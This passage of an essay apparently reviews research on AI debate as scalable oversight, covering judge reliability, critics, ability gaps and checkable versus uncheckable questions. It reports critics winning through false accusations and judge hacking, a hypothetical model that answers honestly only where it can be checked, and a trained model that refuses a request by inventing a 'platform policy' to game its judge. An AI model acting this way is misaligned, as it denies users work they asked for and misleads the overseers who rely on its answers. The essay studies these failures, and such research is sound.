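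This is why a policy (the model being trained) can improve while its judge gets worse, and why the direction of the judge's errors matters. False rejections slow learning, while false acceptances can teach the model to cheat.

Debate training can fail if the judge is too unreliable. If the critic wins almost every time, as in DeepMind's early runs, the advantage of being right disappears and accuracy can collapse. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds through mathematical analysis that learning through debate is brittle, so an unreliable judge may cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy. It also finds that making the debaters opponents can work less well than having them cooperate.

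The word limit is the best-supported explanation for why judge hacking fell in DeepMind's experiment but grew in the smaller one. DeepMind penalised critiques that went over a limit of at most 150 words, while the other critic could write several hundred words per turn. Without a limit, DeepMind's critic also came to dominate. Speaking last probably helps a critic, but it can't alone explain the difference, because DeepMind's critic spoke last too.

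Kenton and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions, so the researchers had to limit how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to report and can win most debates only by making false accusations. DeepMind's proposer made more mistakes, so its critic had more chances to win honestly. DeepMind's judge was probably also harder to persuade. Neither team tested these explanations separately.

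The two teams also used different baselines. DeepMind compared a judge that had a critic's help with one that didn't, while the smaller experiment measured the decline from the judge's starting performance. A critic can protect a judge from the proposer while also exploiting the judge itself.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Debate training is based on the assumption that the critic has to improve along with the proposer. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, found little evidence for this using a substitute for training that takes fewer resources.

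For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted whichever of 10 or 20 solutions the judge rated most likely to be right. This imitates training, which also favours whatever the judge rates highly. They imitated a trained critic in the same way, by choosing the critique that most lowered the judge's probability for each solution.

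This takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per question, so the main experiment had only 28 questions. They covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. Sonnet could solve every question some of the time, but usually failed.

Without a critic, choosing the judge's favourite solution raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but made the programming answers worse. Adding a critic improved the programming answers and the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply then helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on Lean, where the judge accepted more proofs and fewer of them were correct. Giving the proposer a longer thinking budget instead of a debate worked better on Lean but worse on programming and puzzles.

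Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference overall. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the results varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because they were more likely to include an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critiques didn't include such an input, and choosing them made the results worse.

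One of the successful critiques helped the judge even though it was partly wrong. The program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a network. The simplest case that exposes the error has three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle. The formula gives six steps, but the correct average is five. A weak critique also calculated six, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique incorrectly calculated four, but it still disagreed with the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

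The correct number is five. The walker takes one step to reach an end. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The strong critique was right that the program fails in this case, but its calculation was wrong. The judge reached the right verdict, and selecting solutions by such verdicts would improve answer accuracy, even though the critic won with a false statement.

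A comment under Arcadia Alignment's post suggests that extra critiques can still help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique had little, except on programming questions when the proposer could reply. If this holds more generally, a developer might get most of the benefit of debate by asking an untrained critic for several critiques.

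DeepMind's results suggest the opposite. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues didn't train the critic alongside the proposer, and the proposer did no better than it had without a critic. They conclude that training both together is essential.

The difference may lie in what the proposer could learn. Training can teach a model new tricks and let it carry them from one question to the next, while choosing among 20 ordinary solutions can only favour tricks already in them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. An untrained critic might therefore handle ordinary mistakes well enough but fail once the proposer has learned a trick that works on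 every question.

Arcadia Alignment's researchers likewise say that a better critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Their debaters had no hidden reasoning, so critics sometimes raised false objections and withdrew them before finding a real one. This could make the judge, which answered with a single word, suspicious. A full training run comparing a fixed critic with one that learns, with the same questions and judge, would do more to settle the disagreement.

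### What a developer could see without the answer key

On a task without an answer key, a developer would see only the share of answers the judge accepts, shown in the last column of the table. The proposer has far more reason to give right answers when the judge accepts 33% of them than when it accepts 97%, even though the model would look poor in the first case and excellent in the second. Approval could rise because the answers have improved or because the judge has become easier to fool, and it could fall because the critic has become better at finding mistakes or at inventing them.

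A steady acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace or may have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues addressed this by testing each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to improve for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, which was also when answer accuracy levelled off. A developer could run this test without an answer key, but it would show only when the debaters had stopped getting better at winning, not whether they won because they were right.

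Someone reading the debates would easily spot a critic that condemns every solution in the same emotional language, or a proposer that keeps telling the judge how convincing it is. The mistake about letter 9 is harder to notice because the solution reads well and its arithmetic is correct.

Developers could also mix in questions that have answer keys and periodically check the judge on those. These checks would probably have revealed the judge's decline in both experiments, since the decline happened across the whole set of problems. They would not reveal a judge that remained reliable on the questions with keys but failed on the others.

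## Does debate help less as the judge falls further behind the debaters?

Debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters, and the gap will probably widen as AI systems improve. If the thesis is right, debate should help less as this happens, and beyond some point it might leave the judge worse off than no debate would.

Most of the evidence is about judge accuracy in debate without training. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether debate helps less as the judge falls further behind, because a weak judge makes more mistakes than a strong one whatever it reads. An experiment has to compare the same judge with and without the debate. Some researchers compare debate with consultancy and others with a judge who sees no arguments, and the choice of comparison can change the result.

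### Judges who couldn't see the text

Early experiments gave the debaters a text and hid it from the judge. Parrish and colleagues tried this in 2022 with reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, and debates of one or two turns didn't help people find the right answers, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models and people, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters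 became more persuasive.

The judges in these experiments had less information than the debaters. For example, a judge who hasn't read a detective story can't say who took the necklace, but will understand at once if a debater quotes the sentence in which the butler hides it. Debaters in such experiments could often support their claims with verified quotations, and a single quotation can be enough for the judge to know as much as they do about that point.

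An ability gap is harder to close. A judge who can't program may read every line of a faulty program and still not see which line is wrong. Quoting the line doesn't help, because the judge has already read it. The debater has to explain the fault, and the judge has to be able to follow the explanation. The thesis is about this gap, since everyone in the debate can read an obfuscated argument in full without finding its flaw.

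A small experiment in the forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* varied the two gaps separately. Claude Opus 4.6 invented three fictional continents and wrote 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read the description of a continent and debated. The judge, which had not read it, was either another copy of the same model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

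When the judge matched the debaters in ability but knew nothing about the continent, the dishonest debater won only 1.9% of the debates. With the smaller judge, the dishonest debater won 18.6%. An ability gap therefore helped the dishonest debater far more than an information gap did in this setting. But the experiment didn't include judges who saw the two answers without a debate. In the published example, the right answer contains more specific figures than the wrong one, so a judge might have guessed well without any arguments.

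The judges could also ask another model whether the description supported a claim made in the debate. With two questions, the dishonest debater won more often than with none, 9.4% of the time against the larger judge and 26.1% against the smaller one. The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers. For example, it asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checking model answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater on the main question. The larger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions, but this result comes from only 39 debates. Limited fact-checking may therefore make a judge less accurate than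 no fact-checking, and people overseeing a more capable system will often be able to check only a little.

### Judges who could see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. Debate generally did better than consultancy, but it was little better than letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues interpret these results as showing that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the same model. One possible reason is that developers train language models to answer questions, not to judge arguments between other models.

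*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines the general relationship between ability and successful oversight. The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They also rated each model separately on how well it judged debates and how well it argued in them. All the ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

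The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four question sets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. But more capable debaters were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer, probably because a stronger model also argues better for the right one. Two of the other sets showed a similar pattern, and on the fourth neither judging nor debating skill changed much. This is some evidence against the thesis, because it suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on how capable the judge is and doesn't fall just because the debaters improve.

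Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a weak system could oversee one that is 400 points more capable. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each system checks one slightly stronger than itself and, if the check succeeds, helps oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

Debate's estimated chance of success was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates for the other games studied were lower, such as 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in a program, but a player who guesses at random almost never wins those games.

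The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart and no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues didn't test judges without a debate, so their figures can show that weaker judges make more mistakes, but not that debate helps them less. The judges also couldn't see the source texts, so their mistakes may come from having less information than the debaters as well as less ability.

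### Code, puzzles and mathematics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, measured what debate adds for judges who could see the whole task. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

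The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer gets a low score, as it would on the Matthews coefficient used in DeepMind's experiment.

On the puzzles, the judges were far behind the debaters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them without help, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Flash's macro-F1 was 0.14 higher with debate than with consultancy. In debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 60.5% of the puzzles, the judge was Opus 4.5, which solved 28.8%. Its macro-F1 was 0.157 higher with debate.

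The programming results were less consistent. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the problems and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. Debate added 14 points, but only 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The gap between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) and its smaller judge (59.0%) was almost the same, but debate made no measurable difference. It also made no measurable difference when the 35B Qwen model debated and a 4B Qwen model judged. The researchers might have missed gains of up to about three to five points in these two pairings.

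Debate helped a great deal at the two widest gaps in problem-solving ability between judge and debaters. A judge can check a solution without being able to solve the puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash rarely found the rule itself, but once a debater had stated one, it could test that rule on the example grids.

The gpt-oss pairing and the smaller Qwen pairing showed no gain. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who had seen only the solution, and the Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. These results therefore don't show that the judge was too far behind to benefit from debate.

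The judges in these pairings also checked less when there was a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict, it had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Since the poor critics and the reduced checking occurred in the same two pairings, we can't tell from this experiment which problem mattered more. The whole explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

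### Changing only the judge

The same researchers tested the effect of the gap more cleanly by keeping the programming debates unchanged and replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that had written the debates. The table gives each judge's macro-F1.

| What the judge read | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

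Over the range tested, debate helped more when the judge was further behind. With the stronger judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, because that judge did much better without a critic but hardly any better with one.

The weaker judge almost caught up with the stronger one because it could rely on the critic to spot mistakes. In all three pairings that benefited, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score. This helps if the critic is reliable, but it also means that the judge tends to miss the mistakes the critic misses.

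Elasky and colleagues addressed this problem in an updated account of their work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). When the critic was wrong about a program, the 35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, dropped from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of that drop is expected, since the programs that fooled the critic were probably harder. But the researchers concluded that much of the benefit likely came from judges accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although they had instructions to check.

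That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that successful judges checked the critic's claims. In their review, the 35B judge checked these claims in 98% of debates, but the review included only debates with correct verdicts. A judge might also check a claim carefully and still repeat the critic's mistake, particularly when the two models come from the same family, as they did in every pairing.

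The critic in these debates had no incentive to mislead, because it could agree with a solution it judged correct. A commenter on the updated account objected that this was not really adversarial debate and looked more like a grading system with an assistant. The objection matters because a judge who can't check much has to rely more on the critic as the gap between judge and debaters grows, and that reliance helps only while the critic's statements match its own assessment. When Google DeepMind rewarded a critic for winning, the critic learned to stop conceding that solutions were right.

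Longer debates didn't reduce the judge's dependence. The critic's opening statement produced all of the benefit. In the theory of debate, later replies should narrow a large disagreement to a step that the judge can settle, and so protect the judge when an opinion is wrong. The judges here seem to have gained from a second opinion but little from this narrowing.

### A comparison that changes the result

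The updated account also adds olympiad-style mathematics, which makes eight pairings of models and tasks. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. On mathematics, consultancy was often worse than showing the judge the solution with no arguments, because judges tended to believe a proposer who defended its own work.

For gpt-oss, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 on mathematics from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746. The judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate only undid the harm from consultancy. The judge with 4 billion parameters also did best with the solution alone, scoring 0.625, compared with 0.575 with debate and 0.541 with consultancy. The 35B Qwen judge improved from 0.641 with the solution alone to 0.690 with debate.

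Compared with the solution alone, debate clearly improved the judge's score in perhaps four of the eight pairings. With debate, the small judge scored worse on mathematics and about the same on programming. The mathematics result is more worrying, and it suggests that a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from arguments.

The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 made debate look better than it was, since judges tend to score higher on it when they accept and reject answers in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues responded with a measure on which judges who guess at random score zero, however often they accept an answer, and the five gains over consultancy remained. The gains were smaller in plain accuracy, at about 11 percentage points on the puzzles, 7.6 for the Qwen pairing on programming, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

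### People compared with language models

Carro and colleagues tested people and language models on the same debates. They recruited 507 people online and wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

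In the main debate group, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, helps people.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The main group began well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it might have improved somewhat on a second attempt anyway. Three other groups that read debates started close to 50%. Their accuracy rose by about 4, 8 and 11 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One of these groups was asked a second question about a related fact instead of the one debated. Accuracy rose in all four groups, so a real benefit is likely, but 16 points may be too high an estimate. Even after the debate, the main group was wrong more than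 40% of the time.

Language models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. Three other commercial models hardly changed or improved slightly. All three small open models got worse, but the drop was clear only for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. It fell from 72.3% before reading the debates to 47.5% after, no better than a coin toss.

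The study's title is therefore a little too sweeping, since at least one model did correct its judgments. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models' training had probably covered most of these facts and left little to learn, whereas people started out knowing almost none of them.

To make the models more like mistaken people, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the subject. With such a belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because each model was instructed both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its assigned view may just have been following the first instruction.

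People were presumably the judges furthest behind Opus 4.5 in knowledge, yet they benefited from debate while Gemma lost most of its knowledge. This makes more sense if judges can fall behind in different ways than if the gap is a single distance. People may mainly have lacked information, while the small model lacked the ability to weigh arguments. A person who has never heard of the Joint European Torus can still notice that one debater's account is more consistent. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have.

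Adding more judges did not reliably make up for the lack of better ones. Enlarging panels of language models from three judges to seven didn't change accuracy significantly. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority ended up wrong. Groups of people who voted without discussion did better. The accuracy of their decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

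### Decline, middle range or minimum competence

The table shows the main results. Effects from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are changes in macro-F1 compared with consultancy, and those from Carro and colleagues are changes in accuracy compared with the judge's answer before the debate.

| Study and judge | Type of gap | Size of gap | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people | Information | Text hidden from the judge | Better than consultancy |
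| Kenton and colleagues (2024): language models | Ability | Several sizes | Little gain over answering directly; sometimes a loss |
| Engels and colleagues: language models | Both | 400 Elo points, extrapolated | 51.7% success, where guessing gives 50%; not compared with no debate |
| *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*: Llama 8B | Both | 8B judge, 70B debaters | Dishonest side won 18.6%; not compared with no debate |
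| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*: Gemini 3 Flash | Ability | Solves 12.5%; debaters 62.5% | +14.0 points |
| Same study: Opus 4.5 | Ability | Solves 28.8%; debaters 60.5% | +15.7 points |
| Same study: Qwen3.5-35B | Ability | Solves 65.2%; debaters 73.7% | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Same study: Qwen3.5-122B | None | Same model as the debaters | +3.3 points |
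| Same study: gpt-oss-20B | Ability | Solves 59.0%; debaters 67.7% | No clear effect |
| Same study: Qwen3-4B | Ability | Solves 52.0%; debaters 65.2% | No clear effect |
| Carro and colleagues: people | Mostly information | Non-experts; debaters Opus 4.5 | +16.3 points; +4 to +11 in other groups |
| Same study: GPT-5.2 | Ability | Small | +5.6 points |
| Same study: Claude Sonnet 4 | Ability | Small | −6.3 points, possibly chance |
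| Same study: Gemma 3 4B | Ability | Large | −24.8 points |

These results don't fit a steady decline in debate's benefit as the judge falls further behind. Some of the largest gains came when the debaters were furthest ahead of the judge in problem-solving, and the benefit shrank when the Qwen judge caught up with its debaters.

The evidence fits better with debate helping most when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. If the judge is as good as the critic, there is little to gain, because the critic knows nothing useful that the judge doesn't. If the judge can't follow the arguments, they may confuse it. Carro and colleagues tentatively interpret both their own results and those of Kenton and colleagues as showing such a middle range, but note that they didn't vary the gap directly. When the gap is large, the problem may be less the gap itself than the judge's lack of basic competence.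 The judges that clearly did worse after reading debates were very small models, which might do badly even with weaker debaters.

If debate's usefulness depends on the gap in ability between judge and debaters, people will eventually fall too far behind for it to help as AI systems improve. But a person who can follow today's arguments might remain a good enough judge indefinitely if what matters is the judge's own competence. The prime-counting debate works this way in theory, since the judge only has to divide 15 by 3, however clever the debaters are.

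To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to keep the judge fixed and make the debaters stronger. Engels and colleagues' flat line for debaters and Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasive debaters suggest that judges can cope with stronger debaters on the same questions. In DeepMind's 2026 training experiment, a critic still improved the proposer's answers when researchers weakened the judge. On present evidence, whether debate helps depends more on having a minimally competent judge and a critic with something to add than on the size of the gap between judge and debaters.

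But the thesis is also about harder questions, and these studies mostly changed the models while keeping the questions the same. More capable systems will work on questions whose honest arguments are longer and rest on less familiar steps. Harder questions could therefore require a more competent judge, even if more skilled debaters don't. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that on some questions both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge to understand, and that the debate would end in a stalemate.

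None of these experiments isolates obfuscated arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* says the problem doesn't directly apply to its form of debate, and in Carro and colleagues' study each debater had only about 300 words, hardly enough to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps. The dishonest debaters were ordinary models told to defend a wrong answer and had not been trained to build a case that nobody could fault, and every question had a known answer.

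## What results on checkable questions can show about uncheckable ones

Experimenters need to know the right answer to score a debate, so somebody could check every question in these experiments, even when the judge could not. But debate is meant for questions that nobody can check. We would expect good scores on checkable questions whether debate works everywhere or fails only on the uncheckable ones.

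Suppose someone thinks three possibilities are equally likely: debate works on all questions, it works only on questions somebody can check, or it doesn't work at all. An experiment on mathematics problems has a 90% chance of succeeding in the first two cases and a 20% chance in the third. If it succeeds, the first two possibilities each rise from 33% to 45%, and the third falls to 10%. This person now has more reason to think debate works on uncheckable questions, but no more reason to favor the first possibility over the second. If the experiment fails, the first two drop to 10% each.

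We would therefore learn more from a failure on checkable tasks than from a success. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment starts with tasks that have answer keys. It argues that if debate training can't improve answers there, it almost certainly won't do so on fuzzier tasks. That may be slightly too strong, because debate rules that require a stable argument could fail on mathematical proofs and still settle whether a drug works.

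### Reasons to expect the results to carry over

In DeepMind's experiment, the judge never saw the reference answers. When it couldn't solve a problem, it also couldn't tell whether a reference answer existed. The rewards depended only on the judge's verdicts, so training ran as it would have without any reference answers.

The researchers did have the answer key, though, and it helped them design the game. They could have seen without it that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but they needed it to learn that limiting the length of critiques improved the answers as well as making the debates closer. Kenton and colleagues say that balancing the game takes some care and iteration. They ultimately have in mind tasks such as open-ended research and summarizing what a coding agent did. A developer working on those would have to make such adjustments without knowing whether they improved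 the answers, or copy the settings that worked for mathematics.

Rewarding a model for correct answers might also make it generally honest, even on questions nobody can check, just as DeepMind's researchers fear that rewarding it for cheating can make it generally unscrupulous. The debate experiments didn't test this, and in DeepMind's, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A model that gives correct answers because they win debates may stop giving them on questions where other answers win.

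### Reasons to doubt it

Questions with known answers are an unusual sample, because for most of them somebody has found an argument of manageable length and other people have checked it. Competition problems are an extreme example. The ones DeepMind used were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives students three hours for 15 problems.

The flaw in an obfuscated argument is hard to find because the argument has too many steps for a critic to check. If a solution has only 20 steps, a critic as able as the proposer can check them all. Debate could therefore work perfectly on such problems without the critic ever facing the difficulty that worried Barnes and Christiano.

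A capable system might also detect which of its answers people can check. DeepMind's model had to put its final answer in a box at the end of the solution, a format that suggests automatic marking. A question about whether a plan for training the next model is safe would look quite different. A deceptive model could answer the first kind of question honestly and mislead people on the second. Jang and colleagues showed that models can make this sort of distinction if trained to.

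A model could drift the same way without intending to mislead. Over many debates, it may learn that careful work wins when the judge can follow it and that impressive writing wins when the judge can't. Arcadia Alignment's researchers worry that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can make the test more realistic by using questions whose answers only a group of experts knows. Non-experts try to answer them with the model's help, and the method being tested succeeds if they do as well as the experts. Bowman and colleagues formalised this approach in 2022, building on work by Ajeya Cotra (2021). They called it *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The physics debates at OpenAI had much the same structure.

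Sandwiching can test a very wide gap between judge and debaters, but only on questions that experts can answer. It also favours questions that experts agree on, and they often agree because they can follow the argument.

First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set for AI systems, is close to the limit of how hard a question can be and still be checkable. Experts contributed ten research problems that they had already solved, at least a couple of which had been open for years. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Mathematicians from other fields could judge debates about the model's proofs, and the experts who set the problems could then say which debater was right. But an expert's own proof doesn't settle whether a different proof is sound, so the experts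 would still have to read the model's proof, and they might miss the same flaw as the judge.

### A stronger judge in place of the truth

When no expert is available, a stronger AI model that took no part in the training can stand in for the answer key. An experiment at Meta and Yale, which didn't involve debate, showed that this can go badly wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to ordinary user requests, which have no answer key.

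A judge scored each response from 0 to 9. The judges were small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, taught to imitate the scores of a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The larger model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests, and its scores served as the substitute for the truth.

Models trained against judges that gave a score straight away ended up with nearly the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Here gpt-oss-120b worked as a substitute, because the gap between its scores and the judge's exposed the reward hacking.

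Models trained against other judges, which reasoned in writing before giving a score, improved on both measures. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave these models rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. Anyone who looked only at these scores would have concluded that training had worked.

Then the researchers read the responses. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade it to write text. It added a line to make its response look finished, praised the refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

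Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to include a warning about the trick, but it still gave high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's creative writing over that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The substitute, gpt-oss-120b, probably failed in part because it wasn't independent of the training judges. The reasoning judges had learned by copying its written reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots. The researchers also trained judges to reason without copying. The smaller of these agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely as its copying counterpart had, but gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the models that learned to exploit it. A developer would therefore do better with a substitute that has no connection to the training judge. Even that might not be enough, because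 the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had learned from. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

These results give reason to doubt that a stronger model's approval shows debate works on questions without an answer key, but they give little reason to distrust debate itself. A critic could have pointed out that the user never got the 350 words, and a judge could have confirmed it at a glance. The researchers caught the trick because it was obvious to any reader, and they might have missed one buried in a long research report.

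### Later answers and planted flaws

Researchers could also hold debates before anyone knows the answers, seal the verdicts and score them when the answers arrive. That would stop them from adjusting the rules to fit the answers. But the questions that people settle soonest are probably the easier ones, and some questions will never be settled. A correct verdict is also weak evidence that debate helped if the judge could have guessed it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that mathematicians had for decades assumed the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was true before a proof appeared in November 2026, so a judge would have picked the right side without reading the debate.

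Researchers can test arguments of any length without waiting by taking a correct argument and changing one step. Because they know where the flaw is, they can check whether the critic finds it and whether the judge believes the critic. However, the changed step usually doesn't follow from the steps before it, so a careful reader can spot it. The flaw in an obfuscated argument doesn't stand out this way, so a critic could find every planted error and still miss that kind of flaw.

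### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI-written mathematics is better material because it contains long arguments that few people understand but a computer can sometimes check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

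About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a computer-checked proof in Lean (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. A day after releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit.

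The most celebrated result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann Hypothesis says that all of them, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model claimed the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript gave a still weaker limit of 11/12. Human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the proof, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he was still reviewing it. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton (2026) had found no completed peer review of both manuscripts by 29 October.

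On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran it through several independent proof checkers and certified both the statement and the proof the next day. OpenAI's weaker claims follow from the hypothesis, so they must be true, but OpenAI's own proofs of them could still be flawed. An experimenter would have to check those proofs to know whether a judge had been right to accept them.

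Other results are less settled. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November nobody had finished checking it, according to a Financial Times story summarised in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The result made number theorist Dongryul Kim's work easier, but he said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Soon after the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

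Asking another AI model doesn't settle whether a proof is correct. When a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's release, it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A judge who can't follow the proof can't tell whether such a critic has found a mistake or is bluffing.

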